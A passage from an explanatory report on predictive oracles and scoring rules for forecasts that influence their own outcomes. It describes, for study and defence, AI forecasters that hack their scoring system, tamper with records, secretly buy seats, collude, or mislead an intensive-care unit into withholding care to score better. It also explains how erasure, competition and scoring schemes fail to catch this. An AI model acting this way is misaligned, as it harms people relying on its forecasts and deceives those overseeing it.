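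An oracle's earlier answers can have the same effect. Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle every morning whether a bank will fail by the end of the month. If an erasure hides the tenth morning's answer, depositors have still read the previous nine. The oracle has an incentive to exploit the influence of its earlier answers if it also pursues later scores, but not if it maximises its score on each question separately.

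### What erasure does not remove

Hiding an answer doesn't stop an oracle from influencing the outcome through other actions. For example, if an oracle answers 0.99 and buys the remaining seats, and an erasure follows, its score is almost zero instead of −0.24.

If the oracle must act before the draw, it would have to buy the seats at all 100 concerts to improve its score at one. Buying them would then add only about 0.0024 points per concert, so even a small score penalty for spending would outweigh the gain. But an oracle that is still running after an erasure, and can detect that one has occurred, could wait and buy seats only when its answer will be scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design needs the perfect box that they assume.

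An oracle might also hack the scoring system. In a reply to Wei Dai, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that this system is a physical machine, and that making it hard to hack is as difficult as making a secure box. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, answered that ordinary training would not push a model towards hacking it. Wei Dai later accepted that the risk remained. A model that minimises its true error and one that minimises its recorded error behave identically until there is a chance to tamper with the record, so nobody can distinguish them by their scores before then.

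Wei Dai also describes a danger that can arise without any tampering by the oracle. If an oracle predicts that a hostile group will later take control of its training signal, it scores best by giving whatever answer that group will reward. Partly for this reason, Wei Dai considers it misleading to call the design both safe and useful.

### Training a system that stops at the current question

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an oracle that already maximises its reward, but developers would have to train one. Wei Dai's title describes that training as online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes. It is supervised because the model learns from correct answers that somebody obtained independently of it, and online because the model continues to learn after release. Because the selection is random, any question can become a training example, and an erasure is the selection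 of one.

Christiano had the same idea for systems that learn from human judgements. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he argues that if a model cannot predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the rest, so a model that behaves well on the training cases must also behave well on the others. This guarantee is strong only for common behaviour. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and the erasure rate is 1%, people will on average read 99 dangerous answers for each one that training can correct.

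Armstrong later described a version that needs no reward. The oracle receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. After each erasure, the designers add a special marker to the series. To get a forecast, they ask what would come next if the marker had just appeared. The difference between this prediction and the one without the marker indicates how much the forecast influences events.

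The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger doubts that training will produce a system that pursues only accuracy on the current question. In his replies to Wei Dai, he describes two ways training can fail to do so. Some training methods reward success across many episodes, as population-based training did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Even methods that don't may produce a system with longer-term aims if such systems are simpler or easier for training to find. Hubinger finds this second failure quite plausible, especially in the real world, where nothing cleanly separates one episode from the next.

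Wei Dai replied that gradient descent should remove such aims. Gradient descent adjusts a model to reduce its error on the current question, which moves the model away from sacrificing accuracy now to get easier questions later. Christiano added that most algorithms in use are known to optimise, at least roughly, for each episode separately. The learners that Krueger and colleagues trained by ordinary gradient descent support this view, although those learners were very small.

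However, this argument covers only steering that makes the current answer less accurate. With two oracles and separate draws, answers of about 0.1 and 0.88 to the question about the bank can both be accurate. Training on the current question's error would then not weaken a preference for the panic, so a shared draw would still be necessary even if Wei Dai is right about gradient descent.

### Asking about an erasure that never happens

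Real erasures are slow and inconvenient, so some designs use hypothetical ones. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does, and bases the reward on the second. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures occur only in the world model that the oracle uses to choose its answer. People can then read every answer, but nobody can compare an unread answer with a real outcome, so accuracy depends entirely on how well the oracle models a situation that never occurs.

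In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals. When users ask it how likely an event is, they can include in the question the assumption that its answer has no effect on the world, for example because somebody deletes the answer immediately. The assumption need not be true, but it must be consistent with what the system has learned.

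Consistency matters because of how conditional probability works. The probability of a jam given that nobody hears the forecast is

(probability of a jam and no listeners) / (probability of no listeners)

If the system is certain there are always listeners, this is zero divided by zero, and every answer satisfies the training objective equally well. Bengio and colleagues warn that a hidden goal could then determine which answer the system gives. They suggest asking a second copy of the system whether releasing the answer would cause harm. This check could stop a harmful answer, but it would not reveal which number was right.

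A merely unusual assumption can also mislead. Suppose drivers miss the forecast only when a power cut takes the station off the air. Power cuts also put out the traffic lights and make a jam 95% likely. A system that learned from these mornings will answer 0.95 when asked to assume nobody hears the forecast. That is correct for mornings with a power cut, but the road authority wanted to know about an ordinary morning without a broadcast.

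*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) offers a way round this. People commit in advance to ignore the system's output whenever a true random number generator produces a particular result, then ask the system to assume that result has occurred. The generator has no connection with power cuts, so the answer returns to 0.8. Although the assumed result may be very unlikely, it leaves the rest of the world as it was. People must really be willing to keep the commitment, and any other AI predictors must also be absent or ignored, for the same reason that the two bank oracles need a shared draw. Occasionally erasing an answer for real would help here too, by giving the system examples to learn from and its developers a way to check the answers.

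Newer versions of Scientist AI, which use consequence-invariant training, focus less on the unread answer and more on what would happen if the system gave a particular answer. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Scientist AI* that predicting this accurately is an open problem. One difficulty is that each morning has only one broadcast, so there is no record of what a different one would have done.

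This approach brings back the problem of choosing when several answers would each come true if published. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to a separate program with criteria that people can audit. Heitzig would rather have the oracle report a range set by a fixed mathematical rule, so that there is nothing to choose. The range is simple to describe if a higher forecast never makes the event less likely and announcing a range never pushes the event's probability beyond what the individual numbers in it could produce. It then runs from the probability when the oracle gives no answer to the fixed point that people would reach from there by asking repeatedly.

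For the concert, both ends of the range are 0.6. If the probability of a bank run without a forecast is 0.2, the oracle reports a range from 0.1 to 0.2. If that probability is 0.65, it reports a range from 0.65 to 0.9. The ring road does not meet the first condition because a higher forecast makes a jam less likely.

The range can leave out forecasts that would also come true. For example, depositors can't see from the range of 0.1 to 0.2 that a forecast of 0.9 would be self-fulfilling. Heitzig's second version includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but its range can be too wide to be useful. In an example about a start-up whose investors read the forecast, the range for the chance of success is 0.10 to 0.90.

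## Forecasts conditional on the response, and scoring rules built for them

A counterfactual oracle can tell a road authority how likely a jam is if nobody hears a forecast, but not how likely it is once drivers have heard one. The authority could ask for both numbers in a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each possible response, much as climate scientists predict temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution. People can read this forecast and act on it, and nobody has to hide any answers or exclude the question. Conditional forecasts are hard to score, though, because only one of the responses will happen.

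### Two forecasts for one epidemic

In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing during an epidemic only if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above one half. Distancing always prevents a large outbreak, and without it one always occurs. Any forecast above one half, such as 0.8, therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast, such as 0.3, makes it 1, so no forecast can be accurate.

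Now suppose the forecaster gives an outbreak a probability of 1 without distancing and 0 with it. The policymakers compare the two forecasts, impose distancing and avoid the outbreak, so the second forecast is correct. The first is also correct, because the outbreak would have happened without distancing. The forecasts affect which response the policymakers choose, but not the probability of an outbreak under either response.

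*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, gives a less tidy example. An intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast is correct, and a model trained on the results would keep swinging across the threshold. The forecast that maximises the expected score is 70%, which denies these patients the extra care. But the pair of forecasts "90% without extra care, 20% with it" is correct whatever the unit decides.

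Conditional forecasts are also easier to learn. The unit's earlier forecasts affected how many patients received extra care, but not the death rate among those who did or the rate among those who didn't. Boeken and colleagues prove that, with enough data and some chance of every response, one round of retraining finds the correct pair of forecasts. This assumes that nothing else connects the response with the outcome. If doctors privately choose the sickest patients for extra care, the death rate among treated patients will make the care look worse than it is. The forecast would then have to account for whatever the doctors had noticed.

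### When a correct forecast is certain to exist

A correct conditional forecast is certain to exist if the listed responses cover every way the forecast can affect the event. If they omit one, there may be no correct forecast, because each possible forecast could change the event in a way that makes that forecast wrong.

To state this theorem in causal notation, let F be the forecast, A the response and Y the outcome. The expression do(F) means that somebody sets the forecast to F and leaves everything else alone. The condition is

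P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Once the response A is known, the forecast F makes no further difference to the outcome Y. Boeken and colleagues call this forecast-invariance. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, it holds if A blocks every path from F to Y, which they write as Y ⊥ F | A. They prove that, for a given diagram, A blocks all these paths if and only if every system that fits the diagram has a correct forecast.

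Sufficiency is easy to prove, since P(Y | A) is then a fixed target and a forecast that states it is correct. The proof of necessity takes an unblocked path and constructs a self-defeating reaction along it, so that the event never has the probability that the forecast states. A particular system can still have a correct forecast when a path is unblocked. In the concert example, a forecast of 0.6 is correct even without any conditions.

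A conditional forecast can still influence the outcome in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose the concert's promoter asks for the probability of a sell-out with and without a poster campaign, and fans can read the answers. Conditioning on the campaign blocks the forecast's influence through the promoter but not through the fans, so the promoter would also have to keep the forecasts private. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant. The forecaster can still influence which dish they order, unless the question also specifies the dish.

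Conditioning also does nothing about a forecaster that buys the remaining seats, because those purchases are not a response to the forecast.

### Talking the decision-maker out of an option

In the epidemic example, an honest forecaster gets a perfect score, so it has no reason to lie, but in the intensive-care unit it can raise its expected score by lying. If it honestly forecasts a 90% risk of death without extra care and 20% with it, patients receive the care and its expected Brier score is −0.16. If it forecasts 90% without extra care and 95% with it, the unit withholds the care, the 90% forecast is accurate, and the expected score is −0.09. The false forecast of 95% doesn't lower the score, because no patient receives the care and so nobody can check it. The forecaster's expected score rises by 0.07, and the patients' risk of death rises from 20% to 90%.

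The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. They proved that if a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision-maker takes the best option. In their example, one option succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. The better option is harder to predict, so the forecaster scores best by claiming that it succeeds only 20% of the time.

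The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 to run a separate prediction market for each option and void the markets for the options not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that this can give traders a reason to misreport. Suppose a company is choosing between solar and wind power, and market prices imply a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. A trader knows that the chance for solar is really 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar market, the company chooses wind, the solar market is voided, and the trader earns nothing for useful information. But if the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the trader collects the reward for the correction.

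Calling off a bet preserves a forecaster's incentive to report honestly only if the forecaster has no influence over whether it is called off. Here, the forecaster's own forecasts determine which bets go ahead.

Boeken and colleagues prove a stronger result. If the decision-maker might respond to forecasts in any way, then under essentially any ordinary scoring rule the forecaster may do best by misreporting even the option that is taken. Suppose again that the options succeed 50% and 25% of the time. An oddly behaved decision-maker takes the second option only if the forecast is at most 0.4 for the first option and at least 0.4 for the second. Honest forecasts lead to the first option and an expected score of −0.25. A forecast of 0.4 for both leads to the second option and an expected score of −0.21, although 0.4 is wrong for both. Making a third of the decisions at random doesn't remove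 the incentive to misreport, since the false forecasts then score −0.22 and the honest ones −0.24.

Real decision-makers are rarely so perverse. The intensive-care unit example is more worrying because a sensible decision rule is enough to create the incentive.

### Paying the forecaster for good outcomes

One remedy is to give the forecaster a stake in the decision. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The decision-maker can get the best recommendation by paying the expert in proportion to how good the outcome is. This resembles McCarthy's proposal to sell the contractor the business.

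Such a payment gives an expert who recommends the right option no reason to state accurate probabilities. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small proper score to it. They scale both the decision-maker's utility and the proper score to lie between 0 and 1, then multiply the proper score by a number Δ smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two options, so that the expert cannot gain by recommending a worse option.

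For the intensive-care unit, let survival be worth 1 and death 0. The expected utility is 0.8 with the extra care and 0.1 without it, so Δ must be below 0.7. Let it be 0.5, and let the proper score be 1 plus the Brier score. The honest forecaster expects

0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.16) = 1.22

The forecaster that talks the unit out of the care expects

0.1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.555

Honest forecasts now score better. A forecaster that keeps the care but reports its risk as 30% instead of 20% loses 0.005, so it also has a reason to be accurate about the option taken.

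But the decision-maker must know the smallest difference in utility, which may be tiny. If extra care lowered some patients' risk by only one percentage point, Δ would have to be below 0.01, and a ten-point error in the forecast would lower the expected score by less than 0.0001.

Chen and colleagues describe rules that don't need this number. They take a convex function that ranks outcomes as the decision-maker does and build a proper scoring rule from it. If s is the stated chance of survival under the recommended treatment, one such rule pays

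- 2s − s² if the patient survives
- −s² if the patient dies

If the forecaster states a survival chance of s and the true chance is q, its expected payment is q² − (s − q)². It therefore does best by recommending the treatment with the highest chance of survival and stating that chance correctly. Its expected payment is 0.64 if it recommends the extra care and 0.01 if it recommends against it. The designer only needs to know that survival is better than death. Rules of this kind exist for anyone who maximises expected value, but they work only when there is a single expert.

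In all these schemes, the forecaster's reward depends on which outcome occurs. This is useful if the forecaster can influence the outcome only through its advice. If it also has tools, it gains from bringing about the approved outcome by any available means, including altering the hospital's records. Hudson adds that decision-makers often can't state their full preferences, and that some outcomes might change those preferences or the ability to report them.

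### Scoring only the error

The second remedy of Boeken and colleagues does not require anyone to say which outcomes are good. Forecasters steer outcomes to reduce the uncertainty term of the Brier score, q(1 − q). If the evaluator penalized only the error, (f − q)², steering would not improve their scores.

The evaluator doesn't know q, but can estimate the error from repeated events. Suppose a forecaster publishes the same forecast f for n similar events under the same response, and a fraction p̂ of them happen. The penalty is

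(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The first term is too large on average because p̂ varies by chance even if the forecast is right. The second term removes this excess, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average equals the true squared error.

Two concerts are enough to show this. A forecast of 0.6 makes the true probability 0.6, and a forecast of 1 makes it 0.8:

| Sell-outs in two concerts | Chance after a forecast of 0.6 | Penalty | Chance after a forecast of 1 | Penalty |
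|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 0.16 | 64% | 0 |
| 1 | 48% | −0.24 | 32% | 0 |
| 0 | 16% | 0.36 | 4% | 1 |
| Average | | 0 | | 0.04 |

The honest forecast has the lower average penalty. Individual penalties are very noisy, but a forecaster that seeks only to minimize the average has the right incentive with any sample of two or more. The proof requires only that a correct forecast exists, not forecast-invariance.

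The method needs repeated events with the same probability, so it can't score a forecast of a single election. A less obvious drawback, inferred here from the Brier formula, is that dropping the uncertainty term can remove the reward for learning as well as the reward for steering. Suppose half of all concerts have a 90% chance of selling out, the other half have a 30% chance, and forecasts have no effect. A forecaster that can tell them apart expects an ordinary Brier score of −0.15, while one that says 0.6 every time expects −0.24. If the evaluator can't tell the concerts apart and scores only the error, both expect a penalty of zero. The forecaster then has no reason to find out more, much as under Chan's constant score.

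The method also doesn't protect the patients in the intensive-care unit. The honest pair leads to extra care and a correct forecast of 20%, while the dishonest pair leads to no extra care and a correct forecast of 90%. Both have an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster no longer gains by talking the unit out of the extra care, but it isn't penalized for doing so.

### Trying every option occasionally

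A decision-maker must sometimes take options that look bad in order to check the forecasts for them. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a decision market, every option must have some chance of being taken for honest forecasting to always be a trader's only best strategy. Otherwise, two traders with different beliefs about an option that is never taken would have the same best forecast.

Randomising isn't enough by itself to make honesty the best strategy. Suppose the intensive-care unit follows the forecast 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time. Under the ordinary Brier score, an honest forecaster has an expected score of about −0.157, while one that falsely reports a 95% risk under extra care has an expected score of about −0.122. The false forecast scores better because the unit rarely takes the action that would test it.

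Chen and colleagues therefore divide each score by the probability of the response that was taken. A response with a 5% chance has a weight of

1 / 0.05 = 20

and one with a 95% chance has a weight of about 1.05. The rarity of the test and the size of the weight cancel out, so the forecaster expects the same total as if the unit had tried both options and scored both forecasts. The honest forecaster expects −0.16 − 0.09 = −0.25, whichever option the unit favours. The dishonest one expects −0.72 − 0.09 = −0.81. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly if any question might be marked and the unlikely ones count for more.

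Erasure is similar, in that one response, ignoring the forecast, has a small fixed probability and is the only one scored.

Randomising can be harmful. Of 1,000 patients of this type, 50 would go without the extra care, causing about 35 extra deaths. Withholding the care from only 1% of them would cause about seven extra deaths, but it would raise the weight to 100 and make the scores much noisier. Hudson notes that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data, and that people often can't commit to taking a terrible option at random or say exactly how likely they were to take it. The forecaster must also believe that the unit will actually randomise.

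Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tried these rules on simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision and learned from their scores. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids randomised decisions by scoring forecasts of observable proxies for the consequences, so the scores don't depend on the decision. However, a proxy is only useful if it closely follows what the decision-maker cares about.

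### Making forecasters compete

Hudson avoids both random decisions and rewards for good outcomes by using at least two forecasters. Each receives its own proper score minus the average proper score of the others, so the final scores always add up to zero. If an easy event raises every proper score equally, no forecaster gains.

The decision rule also matters. The decision-maker compares only the most favourable forecast for each option, then takes the option with the best one. Hudson's main theorem applies to equilibria, in which no forecaster can do better by changing only its own forecasts. If all the forecasters know the true probabilities, it is an equilibrium for all of them to be honest. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the option that is actually best, and every forecast for that option is correct.

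The proof is easiest to follow with two forecasters. Each can guarantee a score of zero by copying the other, and their scores add up to zero, so both must expect a score of zero in any equilibrium. Suppose both tell the intensive-care unit that the risk with extra care is 95%, when it is really 20%. If one of them switched to the honest forecast, the unit would follow it because it is more favourable, and give the care. The honest forecaster would then expect to beat its rival by 0.75² = 0.5625. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both forecasters to tell the same lie about the best option.

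Overstating how good a poor option is fails for a similar reason. If one forecaster's exaggeration gets the option chosen, the other can win by forecasting it honestly. The honest forecast doesn't change the decision, because only the more favourable forecast counts.

Forecasts for the options not taken can still be wrong, but the errors are limited because a rival might profit from a large one by getting that option chosen. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve the result, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

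There can be many options if the question has to specify every detail of the response. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can repeatedly split the options in half and ask which half contains the better choice, so 1,000 options need only about ten comparisons. The decision-maker can also encourage accurate forecasts for more options by choosing at random among the acceptable ones, without risking a disastrous one.

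Competition also helps in the concert example, even without conditional forecasts (this is an original calculation). Suppose an honest forecaster says 0.6, a bold one says 1, and the venue publishes the average, 0.8. The true probability becomes 0.7. The expected Brier score is −0.01 − 0.21 for the honest forecaster and −0.09 − 0.21 for the bold one, where 0.21 is the uncertainty term they share, so the bold forecaster finishes 0.08 behind. The best reply to a rival that says 0.6 is also 0.6.

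### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the idea by training small neural networks as forecasters in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker usually chose the actions with the highest expected utility according to the forecasts. Hudson deliberately trained the forecasters to take their effect on the decision-maker's choices into account, which gave them ample opportunity to learn to steer those choices.

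Forecasters trained without competition became the most accurate about the actions taken, because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable ones. Their average accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both measures of accuracy improved and utility kept rising. Results differed little between forecasters that competed against an identical copy and those that competed against a slightly different version of themselves, produced by randomly switching off parts of the network.

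A second experiment started with forecasters that had already learned to steer. Competition between slightly different versions removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training in which the forecasts could not affect the choice of action. Competition between identical copies did about as well as that training.

These results support the theorem in a setting built to match most of its assumptions. They don't show whether large language models would respond the same way or whether the method works with human decision-makers.

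### Private information and collusion

The assumption that the forecasters share the same information is important, as another original example shows. Suppose option A succeeds 60% of the time and both forecasters know it. Option B succeeds 50% of the time, but only the first forecaster knows this, and the second says 10%. If the first forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes A and both score zero. If it gives B a 61% chance, the decision-maker takes B, and the first forecaster's expected lead is

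(0.10 − 0.50)² − (0.61 − 0.50)² = 0.148

The first forecaster gains by steering the decision towards the subject it knows more about than its rival does. Hudson leaves unequal information for further work, and considers it less of a concern when both forecasters are versions of the same model. But versions of one model may share mistakes, and comparing them can't reveal the mistakes they share.

Two forecasters can't both raise their scores by colluding, since their scores always sum to zero. But if both tell the intensive-care unit that extra care is useless, each still scores zero, the same as if both were honest. Any reason outside the scoring to want the care denied would therefore make the agreement attractive, as long as neither forecaster breaks it to win the 0.5625. With three forecasters, two might also cooperate at the expense of the third.

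An earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules* considers groups that cooperate to raise their members' scores. If the decision-maker uses the average forecast instead of the most favourable one, such cooperation can help, because several honest forecasters together can overturn a lie that none could overturn alone. That result doesn't cover forecasters that collude for reasons other than their scores.

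Competition is also a weak defence against secret actions. A forecaster that gives a probability of 0.99 and secretly buys the remaining seats still beats an honest rival, because the rival doesn't know about the planned purchase.

### Forecasters that can act on the event

Forecasters may have a stake in the decision apart from their score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and will get a small kickback if the mayor rents it. Boutilier adjusts the forecaster's payment so that the payment and the kickback together form a proper score. If the kickback is worth 0.3 points, the mayor can add 0.3 to the score whenever the ceremony is in the park. The adjustment is exact only if the mayor knows the size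 of the kickback. If the mayor has only a rough idea, the method can limit what the forecaster gains by lying but can't eliminate it.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, consider forecasters who can directly change the event they forecast. A market on terrorist attacks might give someone a reason to carry one out, and a company's internal market on whether a product will be released on time might encourage sabotage. Shi and colleagues look for principal-aligned rules, which never reward an action that makes the person paying for the forecast worse off.

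For example, let s now be the stated probability of no attack, so that the rule gives 2s − s² if there is no attack and −s² if there is one. Whatever forecasters have said, their score is 2s higher without an attack, so they can never gain by causing one. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes that an attack has a 10% chance expects to score −0.09 by reporting that belief, but could get a perfect score of 0 by forecasting an attack with certainty and carrying it out.

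A principal-aligned rule still rewards influence, but only in a harmless or helpful direction. Under a strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against the event's probability, is a curve that always bends upwards, so it can't be flat. The forecaster gains by making the event more likely where the curve rises and less likely where it falls, so no strictly proper rule can make a forecaster with tools indifferent to the event at every probability. The designer can choose which direction to reward, but has to know which outcome is harmful. A question such as whether a concert will sell out may have no harmful outcome, and the evaluator may want the forecaster to leave the event alone.

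Principal-aligned rules can also be expensive. Shi and colleagues prove that, compared with a mechanism that ignores harmful actions, the principal may have to pay an amount that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. Prediction markets with scoring rules usually avoid this cost by paying each trader only for improving on the previous forecast, so most of the payments cancel out.

That saving can bring back the incentive for sabotage. Suppose one employee puts the chance of an on-time release at 0.9 and the next lowers it to 0.6. Under the same rule, with s as the chance of an on-time release, the second employee receives the difference between the two scores, which is −0.15 if the release is on time and 0.45 if it is late. The employee therefore gains 0.60 by delaying the product. To remove this incentive, the company has to pay each employee a full score instead of a difference.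 That cost may matter less to a developer training an AI system, who doesn't pay for scores out of a budget, but the developer would still have to decide which outcomes the system may promote.
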